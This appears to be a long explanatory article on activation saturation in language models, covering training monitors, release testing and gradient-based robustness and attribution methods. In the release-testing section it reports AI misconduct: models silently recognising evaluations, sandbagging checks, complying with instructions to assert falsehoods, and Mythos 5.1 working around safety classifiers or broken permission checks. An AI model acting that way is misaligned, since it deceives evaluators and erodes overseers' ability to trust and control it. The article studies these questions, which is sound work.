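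None of these ratios measures a slope. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Motif 3, the slope of normalisation is only about 2% lower for a value at ten times the root mean square than for a value near zero. The alarm for outliers therefore goes off long before normalisation saturates, which makes it a useful early warning but a poor measure of saturation at that moment.

Motif Technologies disagrees with StepFun about clipping, arguing that it discards information about an activation's size and removes the gradient beyond the limit. Instead, it added a penalty to the loss that applies only to feed-forward outputs above 128, or above 1,024 in the last layer. Isolated extreme outliers disappeared, but the growth spread over more channels and the overall size of the outputs kept rising. Because the ratio of largest to typical activation can improve while a layer's outputs keep growing,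 Motif Technologies tracks the root mean square separately.

### The cost of looking inside

Collecting these numbers can slow training considerably. *Step 3.5 Flash* used 4,096 GPUs, which together produced nearly 6 million monitoring messages per training step. Combining them inside the training loop would have taken several seconds and roughly doubled the time per step. StepFun sent the messages to a separate server, which reduced the delay to about 100 milliseconds.

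Saturation is especially hard to measure in attention because FlashAttention never stores the logits. A single head has about 16.8 million pairs of positions in a text of 4,096 tokens, and recomputing their logits would add a large pass to every layer. Huang and colleagues consider both recomputing the logits and changing the kernel unacceptable in a large run, and favour monitors that need only the weights.

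Motif Technologies modified the FlashAttention kernel to track the largest logit in each head, and reports negligible overhead. FlashAttention already keeps a running maximum for each row of logits, so the modified version only has to combine these into one maximum per head. Tracking the maximum therefore mainly takes engineering work. Motif read the maxima every 10 steps and scaled down a head's query and key weights if its largest logit exceeded 100, or 200 during training on long texts. Measuring entropy would require another running total inside the kernel, because entropy depends on all the attention weights in a row.

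A limit of 100 restrains the growth of the logits but still leaves ample room for the softmax to saturate, because a gap of 11.5 can be enough to give one token among 1,000 a weight of 99%.

Monitors based on weight changes also add computation, because they require singular values. For the query-key product, Huang and colleagues computed these from a much smaller matrix with the same non-zero singular values. At a matrix size of 4,000, this cut the time on one processor from 3.6 seconds to 0.12. It was slower than the direct method at a size of 100, but large models have much wider matrices.

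### Samples and averages

Developers reduce the computation further by sampling. Each step of a large run consists of several microbatches, small groups of texts that the hardware processes in turn. Motif Technologies computes its expert statistics only on the last microbatch. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses attention entropy to weight tokens in reinforcement learning, measures this entropy in one middle layer and logs at most 256 tokens per response every two steps.

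A small sample can miss rare inputs, such as the one pair of tokens that sets off a runaway expert, just as it can in tests for dead units. Repeated sampling helps only if someone checks the extremes as well as the running average.

Developers also have to choose whether to measure saturation on fresh training data or on a fixed set of texts. Fresh data covers more inputs, but a change in the data can look like a change in the model. Motif Technologies, for example, gradually shifted its training mixture towards mathematics, code and reasoning. A fixed set makes checkpoints comparable but can miss saturation on other inputs.

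Averaging over layers can hide a severe fault in one layer. If 50 layers each have an attention entropy of 3 and one falls to 0, the average drops by only 2%, to 2.94. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* averages the largest activation in each layer over all the layers. If that activation is 100 in each of 50 layers, a tenfold rise in one layer increases the average by only 18%. Motif Technologies keeps a table of every statistic for every layer and sets its alarms on the lowest and highest values across layers.

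A saturation monitor should compute the entropy of each attention head before averaging, and keep the lowest values as well as the average. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights over all heads before it computes the entropy, which may suit its purpose but would be a poor test for saturation. If each of 32 heads puts all its weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but their averaged weights have an entropy of 3.47, the same as a single head that spreads its attention evenly over 32 tokens.

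### False alarms

A fall in attention entropy is often normal. *S³* (2026) measured it in checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using the same ten excerpts of mathematical reasoning each time. Entropy fell only during roughly the first 2% of training (about 2,900 of 143,000 steps), then stayed nearly constant. An alarm triggered by any rapid early drop would have gone off in this ordinary run.

Low attention entropy can also indicate useful learning. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained small models on abstract, rule-based data before fine-tuning them on other tasks. In one model with eight attention heads, five ended with an entropy of about 0.8 and three with about 3.0. A small subset of the low-entropy heads held what helped the model on the later tasks. Concentrating attention without that training did not bring the same benefit.

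*Learning Less Is More* argues that attention in the upper layers can also concentrate before the vectors it works on are mature, and that this harms pretraining. The same reading can therefore indicate a problem in one layer or phase of training but not in another. Comparing a run with an earlier healthy run of similar design is safer than applying one threshold everywhere.

The number of checks also affects how many false alarms occur. A developer who examines 6 statistics in each of 50 layers every 10 steps makes 3 million checks over 100,000 steps. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the run will produce about three. That is tolerable if a person investigates each alarm, but if every alarm triggers an automatic return to an earlier checkpoint, each false alarm discards training progress unnecessarily.

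A visible problem in the loss may have nothing to do with saturation. In early experiments for *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun saw sharp loss spikes that often vanished when it restarted from a nearby checkpoint. Simulations suggested that rounding errors inside the Muon optimiser were the cause. After StepFun moved the affected calculation to a different 16-bit format, the spikes did not return.

### Predicting which runs will fail

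*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasters could predict a run's failure from its training logs. The study compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. The forecasters included large language models, curve-extrapolation programs, and a conventional statistical model trained on features of the curves.

Each method's score is how often it ranked a failing run above a healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. When the failure was 2% of the planned training budget away, the two best language models scored 0.73. When it was 10% away, the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Two curve-extrapolation methods did no better than chance.

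The results were weaker when the methods had to raise an alarm during the run. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best method detected 41% of the failures. At those rates, if 50 runs in 1,000 fail, the method would raise about 20 correct alarms and 190 false ones. One simple threshold detected more failures, but it used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the 100 failures.

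The forecasters worked from logged curves such as loss and reward, and in some cases also from descriptions and code, but not from the slopes or entropies of individual layers. The failures were also of many kinds, so these figures don't test saturation monitors. They do show that the usual logs give late and unreliable warning, which is consistent with the steady loss in StepFun's run and the improving test scores in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

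Combining several signals may work better than relying on one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, deliberately disturbed training runs and combined performance, gradient and optimiser statistics into one measure. Several of these statistics drifted together before a run collapsed, but no single one was reliable across tasks and types of disturbance. The combined measure deviated by 3.2 after a sudden rise in the learning rate and by 3.6 after noise was added to the weights, with no delay in recovery in either case. It deviated by 8.4 after gradients were reversed, and recovery took 113 steps.

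Zhang and colleagues describe this evidence as retrospective. For runs that collapsed, they measured the drift over a fixed window just before the collapse, and a developer watching a live run doesn't know when that window has begun.

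## The argument that saturation leaves a model poorly characterised

Before releasing a model, a developer tries to characterise its behaviour in a set of claims backed by evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't guide a novice through making a biological weapon and that it rarely misleads its users. Saturation matters here only if it makes some of those claims wrong or leaves gaps that the developer doesn't know about.

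### What developers try to establish

Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. It reports tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well it resists misuse. Some tests examine the model's internal representations.

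Anthropic judged from the capability tests that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Tests of tendencies put the model in situations where it could behave well or badly. For example, when instructed to assert falsehoods, it complied more often than other recent Claude models, mainly where the harm seemed low.

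Tests of resistance to misuse include jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads while working). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both, along with outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, uses results like these to build a case from explicit claims. One claim is that the model could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment. Developers therefore already treat the reliability of their tests as something to argue for, and saturation would be another threat to that reliability.

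The word "saturated" in system cards often refers to benchmarks. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a score of about 100% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, with 30 attempts at each. It concludes that its cyber benchmarks can no longer track progress.

### When the tests run, and on which checkpoints

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set out when or how often to test, and that their schedules differ considerably.

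| Company | Timing of tests |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | before and after deployment, for example when a pretraining or post-training run ends |
| Meta | on a first checkpoint, with further tests if the results call for them |
| Amazon | during training, before deployment and before major updates |
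| Naver | every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |

In the European Union, the main guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, as its drafters explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before they put it on the market. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests miss some of what the model can do.

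The code's examples of trigger points include elapsed time, training compute and stage of development. They don't include an internal statistic such as attention entropy, though a company could add one.

The choice of checkpoint matters because saturation changes during training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints with safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. Some did better on biology and others on cyber or autonomy, so Anthropic used every checkpoint's scores in its capability assessment. Many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. Suppose one checkpoint scores 60% on biology and 40% on cyber, and another scores 45% and 55%. Taking the best of each gives 60% and 55%, a combination neither checkpoint achieved. This is a cautious way to assess dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't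 describe the model people will use.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on the final checkpoints unless it states otherwise. Outside testers sometimes get different checkpoints. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Claude release, notes that METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. An early version and a released model could also differ in how saturated they are, although that is only one of many differences that might keep a test result from applying to the released model.

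The time for testing can also be short. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of alignment tests before it let staff use the model as an agent. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 shows what evidence from inside a model can add. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, learns to describe a vector of activations in ordinary text. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, learns to turn the text back into the vector. Training reduces the average of

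‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should give a worse reconstruction. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors, so a good deal of what the vectors contained did not survive the trip through text.

The method helped explain why early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The eventual language appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data.

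In another test, the model worked out that a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer in advance and relied on that result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

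The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate is sensitive to small errors, because with 50 descriptions per response, wrongly flagging one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The rate also moved as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, which is better evidence that the flags reflect recognition.

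None of this measures saturation. The verbaliser reads the values of activations, and a saturated attention head passes on values just as an unsaturated one does. If two models produced identical vectors but had very different slopes, its descriptions would be the same. Saturation is more of a problem for the attribution graphs, because gradients can be misleading when a component is saturated.

Massive activations could still affect what the verbaliser learns, because the method rescales every vector to length 1. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1 except for one at 10,000, the 4,095 ordinary coordinates together make up about 0.004% of the squared length after rescaling. A description could leave out all of them with almost no increase in reconstruction error. This would affect only the few tokens with a massive activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw rare vectors of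 extreme length in Gemma-3-27B, an open model, but they don't report whether their descriptions of those tokens were worse.

The method has larger weaknesses than this one. The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just read. Each vector takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The results also depend on the layer. In a separate test on a smaller Claude model with a deliberately hidden motive, descriptions from an autoencoder just before the middle of the network included the motive, while descriptions from those two-thirds of the way through included only some of the resulting habits.

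### The argument in four premises

The case that saturation can leave a developer with a poor characterisation runs as follows:

1. Large training runs drive some of a model's components towards saturation.
2. Ordinary indicators, such as the loss and benchmark scores, can miss it.
3. Saturation makes some tests of the model less informative.
4. Developers rely on those tests when they decide whether to release the model.

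If all four hold, a developer could release a model based on tests that were less informative than they seemed. But the word "some" leaves the argument incomplete. The saturated components must be ones that the affected tests depend on, and those tests must matter to the release decision. A saturated router in layer 40 does not undermine a characterisation based on multiple-choice questions and interviews with staff.

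The first premise is the best supported, since it requires only that some components saturate in some runs. StepFun's runaway expert appeared in a 196-billion-parameter model, and next-token entropy has fallen close to zero in several reinforcement learning runs. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that large runs saturate as a rule. The clear record of growing weights is from T5, the weights of the later OLMo model shrank overall, and several of the dramatic collapses happened in small models under deliberately bad settings. Developers of current models also use normalisation, clipping and penalties to prevent saturation.

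The premise is easy to satisfy partly because it also covers harmless saturation, such as when a head reliably selects the right noun. Satisfying it is no reason to think anything is wrong with the model. The argument doesn't depend on a fault, though, because a component that works correctly could also make a test less informative.

A sceptic could object to the second premise that the loss misses saturation only when it is harmless, because a stuck component that made the model's predictions worse would raise the loss and the developer would notice. This is roughly right for common inputs but wrong for rare ones, because the loss is an average. A fault that adds 5 to the loss on one token in a million raises the average by 0.000005, which no one would see on a chart. StepFun's loss curve hardly moved while one expert's output exploded.

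The second premise also depends on what the developer chooses to record. Motif Technologies tracks attention logits and expert outputs during training, and would notice some kinds of saturation early. Measuring attention is also much more practical once training has ended, because a developer can then run a finished checkpoint on a few thousand texts and compute the slope of every softmax without delaying thousands of processors at each step. The premise therefore describes saturation that developers may overlook but could detect.

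### A saturated network as a discrete machine

The third premise is that saturation makes tests less informative, but there is a serious argument that it makes them more informative. A fully saturated network, as theorists define it, behaves like a machine with a finite set of switches, which is easier to describe than one whose parts vary continuously.

Saturation can also let a single test establish a unit's behaviour over a wider range of inputs. Suppose a tester tries an input that gives a logistic unit a sum of 10. Any nearby input with a sum between 7 and 13 produces an output between 0.999 and 1, so one test is enough for that whole range. If the sum had been 0 instead, nearby inputs with sums between -3 and 3 would produce outputs between 0.05 and 0.95, and the tester would need many more trials.

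This is a good argument about small networks. Ten on-off gates have at most 1,024 settings, and a researcher could examine every one. But 300 gates can have about 10^90 settings, and a large language model has far more gates than that, so a list of its possible settings would be finite but far too long for anyone to write down. Many of those settings will never occur, but it takes work to find out which ones do.

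Proofs about saturated networks don't close that gap. They cover whole classes of networks making a single pass over a text, but a model that reasons at length makes a new pass for every token it writes. Most real models are also only partly saturated. In most of the open models that Huang and colleagues examined, the average router spread its probability too evenly to be treated as a switch.

Saturation can also remove the signs that a gate is about to flip from one output to the other. Suppose a gate makes a model refuse harmful requests, and let x measure, from 0 to 1, how far a request departs from the usual phrasing. The gate's output is the probability of refusal, given by the logistic function of k × (0.9 − x), where k sets how steep the gate is.

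| Departure x | Refusal with k = 5 | Refusal with k = 100 | Summed input with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.00005 | −10 |

Suppose testers try only requests up to x = 0.7. With the gentle gate, they see refusals drop from 88% to 73% and have good reason to expect a further fall. With the steep gate, they see the model refuse every time, though it would comply almost every time at x = 1. No one has shown that refusal in a real model works like this. The example shows only that a saturated component can be more reliable on the tested requests and still be harder to predict on untested ones.

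The steep gate's output does not show the flip approaching, but its summed input, in the last column, falls from 40 to 20. A tester who can read the model's internals and knows which unit to read can therefore see the trend, while outside testers who see only text get no warning.

So the objection succeeds for someone who has the weights and can locate the switches, and it explains why saturation might even help interpretability research. But for a tester who samples behaviour and extrapolates, a narrower version of the third premise still holds, namely that saturation makes tests less informative about untested inputs.

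### Tests that need no gradients

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that most release tests do not use gradients. A benchmark gives the model a question and scores the answer. A jailbreak test gives it a hostile prompt and checks whether it complies. If some components are saturated, they are saturated both in the model being tested and in the model that people will use, because the two are the same. The European Commission's code lists evaluation methods such as question sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which people try to provoke bad behaviour), trials with human participants and simulations. Most of these need only the model's outputs.

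Some of the most important judgements rest on even less formal evidence. Anthropic could easily rule out its next threshold for automated AI research if a model scored below certain benchmark levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic instead relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees to rule it out. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Their answers would have been the same even if saturation had ruined every gradient inside the model.

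This removes much of the argument's force, but three routes from saturation to release evidence remain open.

The first is elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include it, and it often involves fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. OpenAI's policy mentions fine-tuning for cases where a company will release the weights, and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The test that follows samples only behaviour, but fine-tuning depends on gradients, so a short round may leave an attention head that is saturated on the wrong token almost unchanged. The developer could then underestimate what a longer effort would produce.

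How often this happens is unknown. Most of the network can still learn, and developers do train helpful-only versions that seldom refuse. No known study shows that saturation has caused a developer to underestimate a dangerous capability.

Low entropy in a model's outputs may also leave it poorly characterised. After reinforcement learning, a model may put nearly all its probability on one response. If a harmful alternative has a probability of 0.00005, a test with 1,000 samples has about a 5% chance of producing it at least once. Ten million uses on similar prompts would produce it about 500 times, even though the developer could truthfully say that the model almost never responds this way. However, saturation also means that fewer samples are needed to establish the usual response. A developer can also assess any particular response it's worried about without sampling it, by computing its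 log-probability.

Rare behaviour is hard to find by sampling, whether or not anything is saturated. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Researchers found no explicit case, according to the result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, even if the checks missed nothing. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A test of 1,000 samples would have at most about a 10% chance of including one such case.

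Some release evidence does use gradients, including the attribution graphs in the Opus 4.6 audit and some searches for adversarial prompts. The argument would apply in full to a developer that relied mainly on such methods to claim that a model was safe. Anthropic did not rely mainly on the graphs for the tool-call finding, because the researchers had already reached their conclusion from the verbaliser's descriptions and the graphs supported it.

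### Missing measurements

No developer is known to publish softmax slopes, attention entropies or similar saturation statistics for a finished model as part of its case for release. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages and a section on the model's internals, but none of its headings mentions saturated activations. The nearest published figures are in technical reports from Motif Technologies and StepFun, which describe related statistics as tools for keeping a training run stable, and in work by outside researchers, who have measured router entropy and the largest activations in open models after their release.

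There is also no known study of the whole chain from a training run to a mistaken claim about a released model. Researchers could train pairs of models to the same loss, limiting the attention logits in one model of each pair. They would measure the slopes in both, put both through the same release tests, and record predictions of how each would behave on new inputs. If the predictions were consistently worse for the more saturated models, that would directly support the argument. If they were equally good or better, that would lend some support to the view that a saturated network is a simple machine.

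Without such a study, a surprising result after release is weak evidence of saturation, because models surprise their developers for many better-documented reasons. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested, or the tests may be too short or too easy. No known source attributes any incident or delayed release in 2026 to saturated activations. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" that summer, it cited greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

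## Gradient-based tests of saturated networks

Most tests that inform a release use only a model's outputs, but some use its gradients. In training, the gradient measures how the loss changes with the weights. Gradient-based tests instead keep the weights fixed and compute how an output changes with the input or with an activation inside the network. Testers can use this gradient to find a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers can also use it to estimate how much each component of a model contributed to an answer.

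A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. In a saturated network, it can be close to zero even when a larger change would have a large effect. Anyone who takes a near-zero gradient to mean "no effect" may wrongly conclude that a classifier is robust or a component is unimportant.

### One boundary, two slopes

When a classifier chooses between two classes, A and B, its softmax depends only on the margin, which is A's score minus B's. It chooses A whenever the margin is positive. At a margin of 2, the probability of A is 0.88 and its slope with respect to the margin is about 0.105.

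Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the margin to 200, where the slope is about 10^(−87). The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores the slope as exactly zero. But the multiplication doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the two classifiers choose the same class for every input.

Suppose a tester alters an image by an amount x, and the original margin is 2 − 4x. Both classifiers then switch to B at x = 0.5.

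| Change x | Original margin | Probability of A | Scaled margin | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 | −40 | 4 × 10^(−18) |

At x = 0, the gradient of the probability of A is −0.42 in the original classifier. In the scaled classifier, it is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A search that follows this gradient would work on the original classifier but never leave its starting point on the scaled one, even though changing x by 0.6 is enough to fool either.

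### Defensive distillation

Researchers made this mistake with defensive distillation, a well-known method for protecting image classifiers that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method uses a softmax with a temperature T. The softmax divides every score by T before it computes the probabilities, so a high temperature spreads them more evenly. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, at the same temperature. The developer sets T back to 1 when using the second network.

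Papernot and colleagues used a gradient-based test that tried to make the classifier assign each image to a chosen wrong class. Distilling the network at a temperature of 100 reduced the test's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped by at most about 1.4 points. The average gradient was below 10^(−40) for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the distilled network, compared with 8 in the ordinary one. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to small changes in the image.

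Their derivation showed that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the scores stay fixed. They expected the network to keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1. But Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the scores don't stay fixed. Training rewards confident answers, so a network whose scores are divided by 100 learns scores about 100 times larger. When T returns to 1, these large scores are no longer divided, and the softmax saturates. In Carlini and Wagner's replication, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

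Carlini and Wagner then corrected the measurement so that the size of the scores no longer hid the slope. The corrected test succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images in the distilled network and 86% in an ordinary network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the test to suit distilled networks.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016, revised 2017), reports a 100% success rate on distilled networks for both datasets. This figure counts changes of any size, whereas the original test stopped after altering 112 values, so the size of the necessary change is a better measure of robustness. On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the original test's success rate from 91% to about 0.5%. But the size of the necessary change had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so the higher temperature had not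 made the network more robust.

Saturated outputs explain most of the apparent robustness, but perhaps not all of it. The average change needed to fool the distilled network was 25% larger than for an ordinary network on MNIST and 82% larger on CIFAR-10, though still small. One older test still failed after the researchers corrected for the size of the scores, and they couldn't explain why.

Computing gradients from the scores instead of the probabilities avoids the flat softmax but can introduce another error. If the lowest score rises from −100 to −90, the probabilities hardly change, but if the highest score falls from 10 to 0, they can change completely. A test that gives every point of score equal weight may therefore miss an input change that would alter the classification. Carlini and Wagner found that this also caused failures on distilled networks, because their scores are so large.

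The distilled network was also vulnerable in a test that used none of its gradients. Images altered to fool an ordinary network often fooled the distilled one too. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that the original defence can be evaded and proposes a variant.

### Masked gradients in other defences

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves a tester without useful gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for it in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine protected a classifier even from someone with full access to it, but gave no mathematical proof.

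Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's own design. With better tests, the researchers overcame six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy on altered images to between 0% and 9%. They overcame the seventh partly, cutting its accuracy to 55%.

Some of these seven defences used steps that have no derivative, and others added randomness, so that a gradient computed once was a poor guide to the average. Gradients can also vanish when a defence runs its input through a network many times, much as the signal shrinks in a deep stack of logistic units. The finding shows how often researchers mistook unusable gradients for robustness, but because the gradients failed for different reasons, it does not show how often saturation was the cause.

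The other two defences trained the classifier on altered images, and neither relied on obfuscated gradients. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, so a defence can make a classifier more robust without hiding its gradients.

### Attributing an output to its inputs

Explanation methods can make the same error. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example with a single input:

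f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the input attributes none of the output to x, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. The attribution to input i is

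(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is correct.

In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Researchers can also use this property, called completeness, to detect errors. In practice they compute the gradient at typically 20 to 300 points, and all of a steep enough function's change can occur between two of them. Suppose an output follows the logistic function of 1,000 × (x − 0.5), and a researcher computes the slope at ten evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 0.95. The slope is almost zero at all ten, so the attribution is close to 0, although the output rises from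 0 to 1. The mismatch shows that the researcher needs more points along the path.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so it doesn't show whether they are assigned to the right inputs. Where the output is flat along the path, the inputs' contributions cancel, but they need not be zero. One input could receive +3 and another −3, and the total would still be correct. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) therefore examines how much the saturated part of the path affects the attributions, and whether the unsaturated part dominates them, as users of the method assume.

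The result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the function is flat along the whole path to 2, so the attribution is zero. This is correct for the change from 1.5 to 2, which has no effect on the output, but it doesn't measure the effect of raising x from 0.

### Attribution patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a language model produce an answer. For example, they run a model on a prompt that names the city Barcelona and leaves the country for the model to fill in. They then replace one component's activation with its value from the same prompt about Beijing and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Each component needs its own run, and on a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion activations from individual feed-forward units alone.

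Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. For a component with activation a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where L is the measured output, such as the log-probability of "Spain". This amounts to extending a straight line from the current point, so it fails when the real curve is flat at that point and steep further on.

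*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attribution patching gives very low estimates for important components when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first token's logit is higher by 10, giving it a weight of 0.99995. Patching that token's key changes the gap to −10, and its weight drops to 0.00005, a change of −0.9999. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at the original weight, 0.000045, by the change in the gap, −20, and gets −0.0009, less than a thousandth of the actual change.

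The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key to get the actual change in the attention weights, then multiplies this change by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model. The method still uses a linear estimate for everything after the softmax, so errors from later layers remain.

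Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the city prompts in the largest model, many of the components that ordinary attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed the attention weights. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement on that task. Many of their experiments used a single pair of prompts, so the size of the benefit may differ on other prompts.

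AtP* also addresses an error unrelated to saturation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% gives a total of 0.001. AtP* reduces this error by blocking the gradient through each layer in turn and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

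### Errors in more recent language models

Later studies confirm that gradient-based estimates are unreliable for some components, but saturation is only one cause. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute noisy estimates of the connections between components to zero gradients and saturation. They compute gradients along a path chosen to avoid the saturated region. They report that the sets of components they identify this way reproduce the model's behaviour up to 17.7% more faithfully than those from existing methods.

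Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a different cause. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and gⱼ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the token's logit is then

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other tokens k.

The two-token formula in *LASER* extends to any number of tokens, and the gradient again disappears without saturation if all the tokens with substantial weight have the same value. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 and the same value, removing either one changes nothing because the other takes over its weight, but removing both can change the output completely. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair and report finding it in every language model they examined.

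In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They compared its estimates with activation patching for the five components with the largest real effects, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested a correction that uses the output's curvature as well as its slope, applied either once or in five smaller steps.

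| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

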